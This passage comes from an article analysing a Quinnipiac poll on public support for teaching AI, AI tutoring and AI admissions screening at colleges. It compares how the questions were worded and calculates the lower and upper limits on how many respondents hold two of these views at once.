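Support was highest for teaching (74%), followed by tutoring (44%) and screening (30%), and the order was the same in all 13 groups in the table. Republicans were the group most supportive of tutoring (51%), but only 33% of them supported screening.

Screening's 30% support can be fairly compared only with the figure for tutoring, because both questions offered "support" and "oppose". The teaching question measured importance, and its total includes people who chose "somewhat important". If only "very important" counted, teaching would be at 42%, slightly below tutoring overall and 12 points below it among Republicans. Teaching therefore ranks above tutoring only if "somewhat important" is treated as equal to support.

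The ranking of tutoring above screening is more certain. One possible reason for it is that a student who gets a bad explanation from an AI tutor can ask a professor or check a textbook, while an applicant may never learn of a bad score. Quinnipiac did not ask respondents for their reasons.

Many people must want AI taught and also object to colleges using it. Without each person's answers, it is possible to calculate only the limits. The minimum for each pair of views is the amount by which the two shares together exceed 100%, and the maximum is the smaller share:

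- Between 33% and 59% of adults think teaching AI important and oppose AI screening (74 + 59 − 100 = 33).
- Between 26% and 52% think teaching AI important and oppose AI tutoring.
- Between 11% and 52% oppose both screening and tutoring (59 + 52 − 100 = 11).

The true figures are probably well above the minimums. If people's answers on teaching were unrelated to their answers on screening, the overlap would be 0.74 × 0.59, or about 44%. It would be lower if people who dislike AI tend to reject all of it, as some who called teaching it "not important at all" presumably do.

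The minimum share who both want AI taught and oppose AI screening is higher in some groups, including Democrats and people with degrees, at 44% each. Among people 65 and over it is 29%, partly because so many had no opinion on screening. Sampling error could move any of these minimums by several points, and by more in the smaller groups.

The poll's percentages don't guarantee that anyone holds all three views. The shares who call teaching important, oppose screening and oppose tutoring add up to 185%, and they would have to exceed 200% to guarantee that at least one person holds all three. Many people surely do, and Quinnipiac could count them from its existing interviews.
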